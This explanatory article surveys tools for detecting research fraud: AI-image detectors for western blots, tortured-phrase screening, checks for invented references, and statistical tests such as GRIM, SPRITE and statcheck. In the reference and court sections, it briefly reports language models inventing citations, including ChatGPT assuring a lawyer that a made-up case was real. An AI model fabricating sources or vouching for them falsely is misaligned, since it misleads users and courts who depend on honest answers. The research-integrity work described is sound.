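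In the test by Hu and colleagues, the mildest JPEG compression cut the average accuracy of the retrained Effort detector from 95.6% to 71.6%. The average gives equal weight to real figures and the output of each generator, so a detector that called everything fake would score 66.7%. At the same setting, the NPR detector fell only from 94.0% to 87.4%. Mandelli and colleagues also found that their one-class approach could withstand JPEG compression. The damage therefore depends on which trace a detector uses, but an editor rarely knows what has happened to a file before it arrives.

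If someone uses AI to replace one band in a photograph of ten, most of the pixels still come from a camera, so a score for the whole image may look normal. *Localization of Synthetic Manipulations in Western Blot Images* (2024) proposes scoring small patches separately and combining the scores into a map of suspicious areas. This worked on blots altered with AI tools that were absent from the detector's training data. But when the GAN-Blot researchers tested the detector on their wholly synthetic blots, it gave them scores close to those it normally gave real images. The detector's scores for genuine laboratory blots were spread almost evenly from "real" to "fake", which would make any single threshold hard to defend.

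### Three free detectors on 96 blots

A peer reviewer who suspects that a blot is fake is more likely to try a free online detector than to retrain a neural network. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested the first three free detectors that a Google search returned. The test set contained 48 fake blots, made in May 2024 with ChatGPT-4 and its image generator, DALL-E 3, and 48 genuine blots from papers published in 2015, before such generators existed. Gosselin cropped every image to four lanes and counted it as flagged as AI-generated if it scored above 50%.

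| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that would be right at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 54.2% | 4.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 87.5% | 3.0% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 41.7% | 2.4% |

The last column applies the formula for positive predictive value from the first section. Suppose an editor uses Is It AI? to screen 10,000 blots, of which 200 are fake. The tool would catch about 192 of the fakes but also flag about 4,492 of the 9,800 genuine blots. Only 192 of the 4,684 flags, or about 4%, would be correct. A flag from Illuminarty would barely raise the chance that a blot was fake, from 2% to 2.4%.

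These rates are uncertain because each group had only 48 images, but no plausible correction would make the flags reliable. Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious for other reasons, which would help. If half the blots in such a group were fake, about 68% of Is It AI?'s flags would be right, but the rest would still be on genuine images.

The results also changed when Gosselin cropped the same blots from four lanes to two. The sensitivity of Is It AI? fell to 58.3% and its specificity rose to 91.7%, leaving the overall accuracy at 75%. An editor could therefore get a different verdict on the same figure by taking a tighter screenshot.

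Luo and colleagues retested two of these services in 2026 on the images altered with ChatGPT Images 2.0. Is It AI? scored an AUC of 0.733, down from 0.903 in Gosselin's test, and Illuminarty scored 0.485, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best of the three tools they tried, AI or Not, scored 0.790. The comparison over time is rough because the two tests used different kinds of fakes, and the companies may have changed their software in between.

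### Chatbots, commercial tools and a committee for courts

Multimodal AI models, which accept images as well as text, might in principle do better by combining pixel-level clues with knowledge of biology. Ma and colleagues tested this with THEMIS, the benchmark whose duplication results appear in the previous section. They gave 16 models panels that AI had generated or partly edited, mixed with other kinds of forgery. The models had to name the kind of forgery, if any, and mark where it was.

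GPT-5 had the highest overall score in the benchmark, 56%, on an index that penalises uneven performance. On the AI-generated panels, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, did best on these panels, at 67%, but scored only 31% on images spliced together from two sources.

Ma and colleagues also measured how well models located the forgery. They divided the overlap between the region a model marked and the true region by the total area the two covered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on AI-generated panels, at 47%, even though it was the worst at identifying them, while GPT-5 scored 19%. The researchers examined 100 of GPT-5's mistakes across all types of forgery and attributed 43 at least partly to a failure to use expert knowledge.

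All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better. The benchmark also includes 152 problems from real retracted papers, but these mostly involve splicing and copying, so its results on AI images depend on fakes made for the test.

Publishers mostly rely on specialised commercial tools. Elisabeth Bik, who uses Imagetwin and Proofig to look for duplicates, assessed them in August 2026 for Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). She said they were very helpful for scanning large numbers of papers but "have trouble" with AI images. They sometimes miss a generated image or flag it with low confidence, and they may flag probably genuine low-contrast images from older papers. She attributed part of the difficulty to compression, which has usually removed the finest detail by the time a paper is published.

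A small check for *GAN-Blot* supports her assessment. The researchers submitted a sample of their synthetic blots to both companies' paid services, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. The sample was one set of images from one generator, so it is too narrow to estimate either product's error rate.

If single detectors are unreliable, combining several might help. Suppose five detectors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote would then be right about 84% of the time. But if compression has removed the traces that all five depend on, their errors will be related and voting will add much less.

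A Canadian team is developing a free tool to help courts identify AI-generated evidence. The tool combines several leading algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo computer scientist who co-directs the project, said in The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) that the tool had seemed effective in the laboratory. On the two occasions when she tried it in real situations, however, the algorithms' results differed too much to be useful.

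Grossman said that images posted on social media are compressed and usually lose their metadata, and that the original may no longer exist when a case comes to court years later. Two attempts are too few to measure how well the tool works. Failing to agree is also better than agreeing on the wrong answer, particularly in a trial, but it leaves the court's question unanswered. Grossman now expects that a solution will also require law, regulation and public education.

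### Whether AI was involved and whether the image is false

Even a perfect detector of AI images would not reliably identify fabricated evidence. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, told Times Higher Education that a researcher might take a real photograph and then use AI to reduce noise, enlarge it or fill in a small part of the background. Classifying the whole image as AI-generated or not then makes little sense. The important question is whether the processing changed anything that the paper's conclusion depends on. Sharpening a faint band until it looked like a clear result might have done so, but removing grain from an empty corner probably did not.

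An image can also be false without AI. If a researcher presents a genuine photograph of one mouse as a photograph of another, a detector would correctly classify it as a real photograph. Conversely, an author who does not disclose that AI drew an accurate diagram may have broken the journal's rules without misreporting any result.

An editor who asks whether AI was used learns, at best, how the image was made. To find out whether the image is false, the editor has to compare it with the experiment. Luo and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows implausibly fast. Their advice is sensible because it applies equally to fakes made by hand. However, the researchers in their study knew the biology and still could not pick out the altered images, so reviewers would probably need to check the figures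 against the rest of the paper.

Luo and colleagues also want journals to require original, uncropped images and to flag files without metadata. Checking for metadata would flag many honest authors' files, since taking a screenshot removes it. Requiring originals is more promising, because an uncropped blot shows the whole membrane, which gives a faker more to get right, and an altered figure should not match the genuine original.

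In *How to Identify and Report AI-Generated Scientific Images*, Bik gives similar advice to scientists who are about to base expensive work on someone else's paper. She suggests asking the authors for the high-resolution originals and being cautious if they don't reply or are evasive. She notes that generators currently struggle to produce large, detailed raw images. Generators may improve, which is one reason to want cameras and instruments to digitally sign their files at capture.

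## Odd phrases, AI-written text and invented references

Software that writes or rewrites text can leave traces in it. Sleuths have found thousands of papers through garbled technical terms, and thousands more contain references to works that do not exist. Better language models no longer garble technical terms, and the newest ones rarely invent references, so both traces are becoming more useful for finding old problems than new ones. AI's recognisable writing style is poor evidence that anyone has invented data.

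### How "breast cancer" became "bosom peril"

Plagiarism checkers look for strings of words that match earlier publications. Plagiarists can evade them with paraphrasing software, which swaps words for synonyms. Older programs replaced words one at a time, even within fixed terms. "Breast cancer" became "bosom peril" because "bosom" is an old word for "breast" and a thesaurus might link "cancer" to danger. *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) also lists "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure and "lactose bigotry" for lactose intolerance.

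Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, gave these substitutions their name. They noticed the first few by chance in computer science papers and worked out which standard term each one had replaced. Searching for those phrases led them to more papers, which contained more odd phrases to search for. In May 2021 they searched for 30 phrases in Dimensions, a large database of scholarly publications. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches of any journal.

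To find the source of the phrases, they entered the correct terms into Spinbot, a free paraphrasing website, and got the tortured versions back. The output varied between runs, so "artificial intelligence" could become "counterfeit consciousness", "man-made brainpower" or "computerized reasoning".

One paper in the journal contained a mangled copy of another study's abstract, about classifying Turkish tweets. The machine-learning term "random forest" had become "arbitrary timberland", but all five accuracy figures were unchanged, including the 89.97% for tweets about banking. Elsewhere the paper expanded CNN (convolutional neural network) as "Cable News Network" and described the parcel company UPS as an "Uninterruptible Power Supply".

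A tortured phrase is strong evidence of rewriting because a specialist has no reason to choose it. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that poor English is an unlikely explanation. Someone who struggles with English grammar will still have read the standard names for methods in their own field. But rewriting does not prove that the results were fabricated. It is a way to hide plagiarism, and a plagiarist may have copied only the background section of a paper about a real experiment.

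Cabanac and colleagues therefore looked for other problems in the journal. The median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Some papers contained unacknowledged images from elsewhere, and one referred to a theorem that it never stated. They estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable papers and asked for an investigation, but did not claim to have proved misconduct.

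### Searching 130 million papers

Cabanac then built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches about 130 million publications every week for known tortured phrases and several other warning signs. A match can be innocent. Dimensions ignores punctuation, so a matched "phrase" may be the end of one sentence and the start of the next. Some phrases on the list are also normal English in the right context. For example, "surface region" can be a garbled form of "surface area", but a physicist could properly write about the surface region of a crystal. Nina Notman reported in Chemistry World that this was the most common phrase on the list in September 2025, appearing in 42,500 papers.

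For this reason, the Screener lists a paper only if it contains at least five tortured phrases or one that is obviously wrong, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". According to IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, a web page from Cabanac's laboratory, only 3% of the papers with any match meet that rule. Volunteers then read the listed papers, since an article about tortured phrases will also contain many of them, and post confirmed problems on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research.

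In January 2025, nearly 19,000 papers contained five or more of the phrases. By September 2025 the list had grown to more than 7,500 phrases, and journals had retracted more than 3,000 papers at the sleuths' request. If all the retracted papers were among the 19,000, that is about one in six.

Retractions are continuing. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported in October that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 papers from three series of conference proceedings, though the article's breakdown by series adds up to 80. One paper discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of smart grids and smart homes.

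The Screener can find only phrases that someone has already noticed. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) tested using a language model to find new ones by identifying phrases whose words were improbable in context. The best version found 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it picked out were tortured. That is accurate enough to give an expert a list of candidates, but not to accuse an author. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, tried search patterns that can each cover many variants. One could match "arbitrary" or "irregular" followed by "timberland", "backwoods" or "woodland".

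Modern language models rarely produce tortured phrases. A model trained on millions of medical texts will normally keep the term "breast cancer" when it rewrites a sentence. Notman nevertheless reported that some publishers' screening systems treat tortured phrases as a possible sign of ChatGPT. Older paraphrasing software is a much more likely source, and Retraction Watch notes that the phrases predate tools like ChatGPT.

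Problematic Preprint Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* offers the whole list of fingerprints as a download so that publishers can check incoming manuscripts. Paper mills can download it too, so even someone using old software can now avoid the Screener. Publishing the list is still sensible because the backlog of old papers is large and their authors can no longer edit them.

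### Chatbot text left in papers

Copying from a chatbot can leave a more obvious trace. Some published papers contain the words "Regenerate response", a button label in early versions of ChatGPT, or a sentence that begins "As an AI language model, I cannot". The Screener had found more than 70 such papers by January 2025.

Unless the paper is about chatbots, these leftovers are close to proof that someone pasted in a chatbot's output. They also show that the authors, reviewers and editors failed to read that passage properly. A leftover in the introduction may mean only that the author wanted help with English, but a chatbot's refusal in the results section suggests that someone asked it to supply the results.

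Cabanac called the 70 papers "the tip of the tip of the iceberg", because an author can remove the trace by reading the text once before submitting it. The old search terms also stop working if a company renames a button or trains its model to word its refusals differently, even if authors are as careless as before.

### Estimating AI use across a literature

Most AI-assisted text contains no such leftovers, but it can still change how often ordinary words appear. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delves" and "underscores" became much more common than expected from earlier trends.

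The method compares the share of abstracts that contain certain words with the share expected from the years before ChatGPT. Suppose 10% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a list, but 22% do. If nothing else changed people's vocabulary, the 12-point gap means AI influenced at least 12% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, and on as many as 40% in some groups of papers.

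James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues found a similar change in 50,000 peer reviews for computer science conferences. Words such as "commendable" and "meticulous" had become more common, and Zou told Notman that language models had written up to 17% of the sentences.

Such estimates cannot identify which authors used AI. In the example above, 22% of abstracts contained a listed word and 10% would have done so without AI, so about 45% of the abstracts with a listed word would have contained one anyway. Authors can also delete "delves" once they hear it looks suspicious, and newer models may favour other words. Researchers can update the list every year, but they still have to compare current word use with writing from before late 2022, which gets harder as scientific vocabulary changes for other reasons.

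### Judging a single document

Detectors for single documents use more than a handful of words. Some are classifiers that learn from examples of human and AI writing, like the image detectors in the previous section. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to produce likely words. Writers with a limited English vocabulary also tend to use likely words, so this method is more likely to mistake their writing for AI text.

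In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues ran a detector for text generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 model on the abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems* and on several comparison groups. The detector scored each abstract from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning it was more likely to be synthetic.

| Abstracts | Number | Scored 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the journal accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
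| Earlier papers from the same journal, with slower review | 50 | 16% |
| Papers from respected applied mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics abstracts, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Abstracts from a Chinese journal, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier papers from 2021 in general | 139,236 | 3% |

The journal's quickly accepted papers differed enough from Elsevier papers in general to justify investigating the journal. But machine translation alone raised the share of the same mathematics abstracts that received high scores from 0% to 20%. An honest researcher who wrote in Chinese and used Google Translate could easily have received a high score. The detector also missed obvious nonsense, giving a garbled passage about football-playing robots a score of only 1.5%.

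Later detectors made similar mistakes with text that had not been translated. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren.

The best commercial detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open-source detector on many kinds of writing. Pangram's rates of false alarms and missed AI text were both close to zero, even when another program had reworded the AI text to disguise it. By contrast, Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, told Notman that adding a few typos was enough to fool detection tools. However,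 a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group of writers, so a journal should test a detector on papers by its own second-language authors before relying on it, and again when new models come out.

Some people are also very good at detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked five experienced users of language models to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. The majority verdict was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or deliberately made to sound human. The five readers noticed words that AI models overuse, as well as formality and a lack of originality. People who rarely used such models did little better than chance.

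Those articles were journalism rather than research papers, which have a more uniform style. People wrote only 150 of them, so even if the readers misjudged none of those, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. Hiring five careful readers per manuscript would also be expensive, and they would need to keep up with newer models.

A bigger problem than accuracy is that AI-written prose is not evidence of invented data. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 75 of the 86 researchers who answered a question about AI tools (87%) said they used them for research. Suppose 2% of papers are fabricated, every faker uses AI to write and 87% of honest authors do too. A flag from a perfect detector of AI text would then raise the probability that a paper was fabricated from 2% to only 2.3%.

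### How software checks a reference

An invented reference is easier to test than a writing style, because anyone can look for the cited work. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* quotes a librarian called Waite, who was trying to obtain articles cited in a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. Waite looked up the journal issues where they should have appeared and found completely different articles.

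Untraceable references existed before chatbots. One paper that Cabanac and colleagues examined in 2021, on blockchain finance, cited works they could not identify. One entry listed the authors as "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song", apparently because paraphrasing software had treated the surname Song as an ordinary word. A reference like that may originally have been real.

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a free checker on the AtomGPT website that automates the lookup. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, first splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year. The software then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest real works. It gives each candidate a score out of 100 for how well the title matches, what share of the cited surnames appear among the real authors, and how well the journal matches. It combines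 them as follows:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The checker gives the reference the score of its best candidate and labels it "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. A reference with the exact title of a real paper but invented authors and an unrelated journal would score 60, just enough for "partial".

Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on invented references that expert reviewers had missed. GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, had scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of them (about 1.1%). Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

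The checker labelled 66 of the 100 invented references as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and six as verified. Its sensitivity was 94% if an editor follows up partial matches, and 66% otherwise. Authors were the most revealing part of a reference, with an average score of 8, compared with 62 for titles. Titles scored higher because many were close to, or the same as, those of real papers.

| The six invented references that passed | Title | Authors | Journal | Score |
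|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two references with the same scores | 100 | 33.3 | not read | 83.3 |
| One reference | 100 | 75 | 14 | 80.9 |
| One reference | 100 | 100 | not read | 100 |
| One reference | 100 | not read | not read | 100 |
| One reference | 92.9 | not read | 30 | 83.4 |

When the software cannot read the authors or journal, it uses the title score in their place, so a reference with a real title and nothing else readable scored 100. If the software scored missing fields as zero, four of the six would drop to "partial", and only the two with well-matched authors would still pass. But a genuine reference whose authors the software could not read would then score at most 75, so editors would get more false alarms.

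The 94% probably overstates how well the checker would work in general. GPTZero's own software had found all 100 references, so the test left out any that an automatic search would miss. The test also included no genuine references, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A real but obscure book that Semantic Scholar does not list could well look invented.

### Why most flagged references were real

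Xu and colleagues did measure false alarms. They built a checker called CiteVerifier and ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. CiteVerifier searches a computer science index, Google Scholar and then the wider web, and flags a reference if it finds no title at least 90% similar to the one cited.

The checker flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739, or 29%, were invalid. The 1,791 false alarms were less than 0.1% of all the references the checker examined, and its specificity was over 99.9%. Most of its flags were still wrong because invalid references were so rare.

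Of the 739 invalid references, 136 were real works with serious errors in their details, and the team could not trace the other 603. An untraceable work may still exist, for example as an internal report. Errors can also spread without AI. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a study called AugMix, probably because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it.

The team also checked 400 of the references CiteVerifier had passed, to estimate how many bad ones it had missed, and found none. But a sample of 400 cannot rule out an error rate of about 0.75%, which would mean about 16,000 missed references in the full set, more than 20 times the number already identified. CiteVerifier probably missed some, because it compares only titles and would pass a reference with a real title and invented authors.

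### How common invented references have become

Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of the papers that Xu and colleagues checked had at least one invalid reference. In 2025 the figure was 1.61%. AI is a plausible reason for the increase, but the earlier rate would account for over half of the affected papers in 2025.

Other audits found sharper increases. An audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet* found that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, according to Neralla and colleagues' summary. The rate was one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026). In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in several large archives and conservatively estimated that almost 147,000 of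 those from 2025 were invented. Invented references were more common in manuscripts with signs of AI writing. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes another study that found nearly 300 papers with invented references from three language-technology conferences, almost all from 2025.

Cabanac has come across an invented reference that resembled his own work. Nature (2026) reported that the reference had a similar title to a preprint he had posted in 2021, but that it listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI, the identifier that should link to a publication, did not lead to the preprint.

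Reviewers are unlikely to catch many invented references. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Checking 40 references by hand takes a long time, and a reviewer has little reason to doubt a title that sounds right.

### Whether newer models still invent references

A language model without a search tool writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words. It can easily combine a well-known author, a suitable journal and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, to list references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of these references that CiteVerifier could not find ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was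 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models were no better at checking references. Given 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, they were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues had turned on web search through an outside service, but noted that this might not have given the models their full search tools.

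Asking for long lists of references is also an unusually hard test. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents. Strict citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. Without such requirements, the models made unsupported claims more often.

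Newer models invent far fewer references. In November 2026 the Russian journalist Vladimir Gubailovsky described a Stanford study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Owen Queen and a colleague repeated the original tests for 50 well-known weaknesses of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever invented references. Retraction Watch ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" the same week.

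Invented references will keep appearing for a while, because papers take months to get through review and some authors use older or cheaper models. Those already in print will remain until someone corrects them. But checking for invented references, like checking for tortured phrases, will increasingly catch only careless people. A faker can run the same free checker before submitting a paper, and can compile a list of real references as easily as an honest author can.

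### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have had the same problem, with more immediate consequences. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers for a passenger suing an airline submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. In 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

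The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It contained more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. That is a minimum, since the database includes only inventions that someone noticed and a court discussed. Courts have an advantage over journals in catching them, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case.

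*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, inventing 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, if errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives courts more to check.

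### Real references that do not support the claim

Looking up a reference can show that the cited work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. One of the papers that Cabanac and colleagues examined in 2021 included a diagram, copied from an electronics website, of what seemed to be a heart-rate monitor. The caption cited a study on finding breast cancer in ultrasound images. If the reference gave that study's title, authors and journal correctly, the AtomGPT checker would still give it a score of 100.

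To catch a mismatch between a claim and its cited source, someone has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. That requires the full text, judgement and often some knowledge of the subject, because a source may support only part of a claim, or support it only in mice. Some publishers are trying software for this. Notman describes Alchemist Review, an AI tool for editors that assesses whether references support what a paper says about them.

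This check matters more when models search before they cite, because they can attach a real paper to a claim it does not support. Authors may not notice the mismatch either. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 AI users admitted to citing papers that AI had suggested without reading them.

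## Testing whether reported numbers could be real

Numbers in a paper are harder to change without creating a contradiction than wording is, because they have to fit one another. A reported average has to be consistent with the number of people measured, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary) and any significance test based on it. Real measurements are also untidy and related to one another. For example, taller patients tend to weigh more. Real data contain these relationships already, but someone who invents plausible figures has to work them out.

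### Averages that no set of answers can produce

The simplest check needs only a calculator. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used the fact that whole numbers always add up to a whole number. Suppose 28 people each give a film a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 3.48. Multiplying 3.48 by 28 gives a total of 97.44. The nearest whole-number totals, 97 and 98, give averages of 3.46 and 3.50, so the reported average cannot be correct.

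GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) works best on small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of averages that someone typed at random. It would catch 25% with 75 people and almost none with 100 or more. The chance of catching at least one wrong average rises when a paper has several, reaching 82% for six wrong averages in a study of 75 people. An extension called GRIMMER applies similar reasoning to standard deviations.

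Brown and Heathers searched 260 recent psychology articles and found 71 with averages they could test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. So GRIM seems good at finding errors. It is much harder to say how many of the errors were dishonest, because authors who invented their data would be unlikely to send it.

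GRIM can also flag an error where there is none. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments by Wisman and Shrira on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk applied GRIM-style checks, and several averages looked impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each man's score combined two or three ratings of the same odour, which made some of the averages possible. In the film example, if each of the 28 people gave two ratings, there would be 56 ratings, and a mean of 3.48 would be possible because 195/56 rounds to 3.48.

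The choice of rounding rule can also change the result. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, the average scores on a set of eight yes-or-no questions included 5.67 and 5.77. The closest possible averages are 5.675 and 5.775, which round up to 5.68 and 5.78 under the usual rule. The 2026 commentary therefore counts both as borderline failures. Brown and Heathers accepted rounding in either direction, so both averages would have passed their version of the test. The journal later retracted the trial article after concerns about its data and p-values.

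### Rebuilding the answers behind an average

An average can pass GRIM and still imply a very odd set of answers. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPRITE, a program that searches for sets of answers matching the published figures. The user enters the average, the standard deviation, the number of people, and the lowest and highest possible answers. SPRITE starts with a random set that has the right average. It then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the standard deviation but not the average. It stops when the standard deviation matches or it reaches a limit on attempts.

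For example, suppose 20 people rate a meal from 1 to 7, with an average of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 2.20. The average passes GRIM because the ratings could add up to 40. But only one combination of ratings fits both figures: sixteen 1s, one 3 and three 7s. If the paper says that most diners mildly disliked the meal, that conflicts with its own figures, because 16 of the 20 gave the lowest rating. With the same average, a standard deviation of 2.30 would be impossible.

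SPRITE also works on groups of thousands, which are too large for GRIM. It finds possible datasets rather than the actual one, and many may fit the reported numbers. It can also occasionally miss a solution that exists. A later program, CLOSURE, lists every possible dataset but can take too long to run, according to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

The user also has to know how the researchers scored the answers. When Sakaluk used SPRITE in the dispute about odours, a search restricted to one whole number per person would have looked for the wrong kind of data. An odd distribution may also be genuine. If the 20 people had reported how many days they spent in hospital last year, most answers would normally be at the bottom of the range and a few at the top.

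### Recalculating p-values

Many papers report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result "significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is calculated from two other published figures, the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the size and design of the study, so the three reported figures can be inconsistent.

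A program called statcheck looks for such contradictions by extracting results from the text of a paper, recalculating each p-value and comparing it with the reported one. Given "F(1,23)=4.5, p=.23", for example, it calculates a p-value of 0.045, so a result reported as non-significant was actually significant. It also allows for rounding, so it accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" even though a t-value of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055. The unrounded t-value could have been as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498.

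Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and could extract results from 16,695 of them. Half of these 16,695 had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that changed whether a result was significant. Statcheck is a poor way to screen for fabrication because these errors are so common. Even if 2% of papers were fabricated and all of them contained an inconsistency, only about 4% of the flagged papers would be fabricated.

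Some flags are also mistaken. A researcher who runs three tests has three chances of a lucky result, and may compensate by multiplying each p-value by three. A p-value of 0.02 then correctly becomes 0.06, but statcheck recalculates 0.02 and reports a serious error. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, argued that this problem alone made the program unsuitable for publicly identifying unreliable papers. Chris Hartgerink had recently posted statcheck reports on more than 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer. PsychOpen reported that some of the supposed errors were false alarms, and the board of the German Psychological Society objected that nobody had checked with the authors first.

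*The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) found a sensitivity of 85.3% to 100% and a specificity of 96.0% to 100%, depending on the settings and assumptions. It also found that corrections for multiple tests were more common than Nuijten and colleagues had first thought, but did not explain the high overall rate of inconsistencies. The median paper in the large survey had 11 results. Even if all 11 were correct, a specificity of 96% would give the paper a 36% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that false flags occur independently.

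The lack of a flag is not very reassuring either, because statcheck may not have read the result. In an earlier comparison with results extracted by hand, it read only 67.5% of them. It requires the exact format recommended by the American Psychological Association and usually skips tables. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 made-up results and found that a semicolon in place of a comma made it skip a result. In one set of 52 results labelled with single letters, it wrongly treated 43 as chi-square tests.

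### Digits that are too popular

If a measurement has more digits than anyone pays attention to, its last digit should be close to random. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, and software can do the same. A standard way to measure this is:

χ² = sum over all ten digits of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

If final digits are random, each should appear about 30 times among 300 measurements. If 7 and 8 each appeared 60 times and the other eight digits shared the remaining 180 equally, χ² would be 75. Random digits would produce a χ² above 16.9 only 5% of the time, so 75 would be very strong evidence that something other than chance had influenced the digits.

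Unusual digit patterns can have innocent causes. Doctors and nurses who read blood pressure from a dial often round to the nearest ten, so genuine readings end in zero far more often than chance would predict. Eye chart scores can contain only certain digits because the chart has only a few lines. An analyst has to know how someone took the measurements before deciding that their digits are suspicious.

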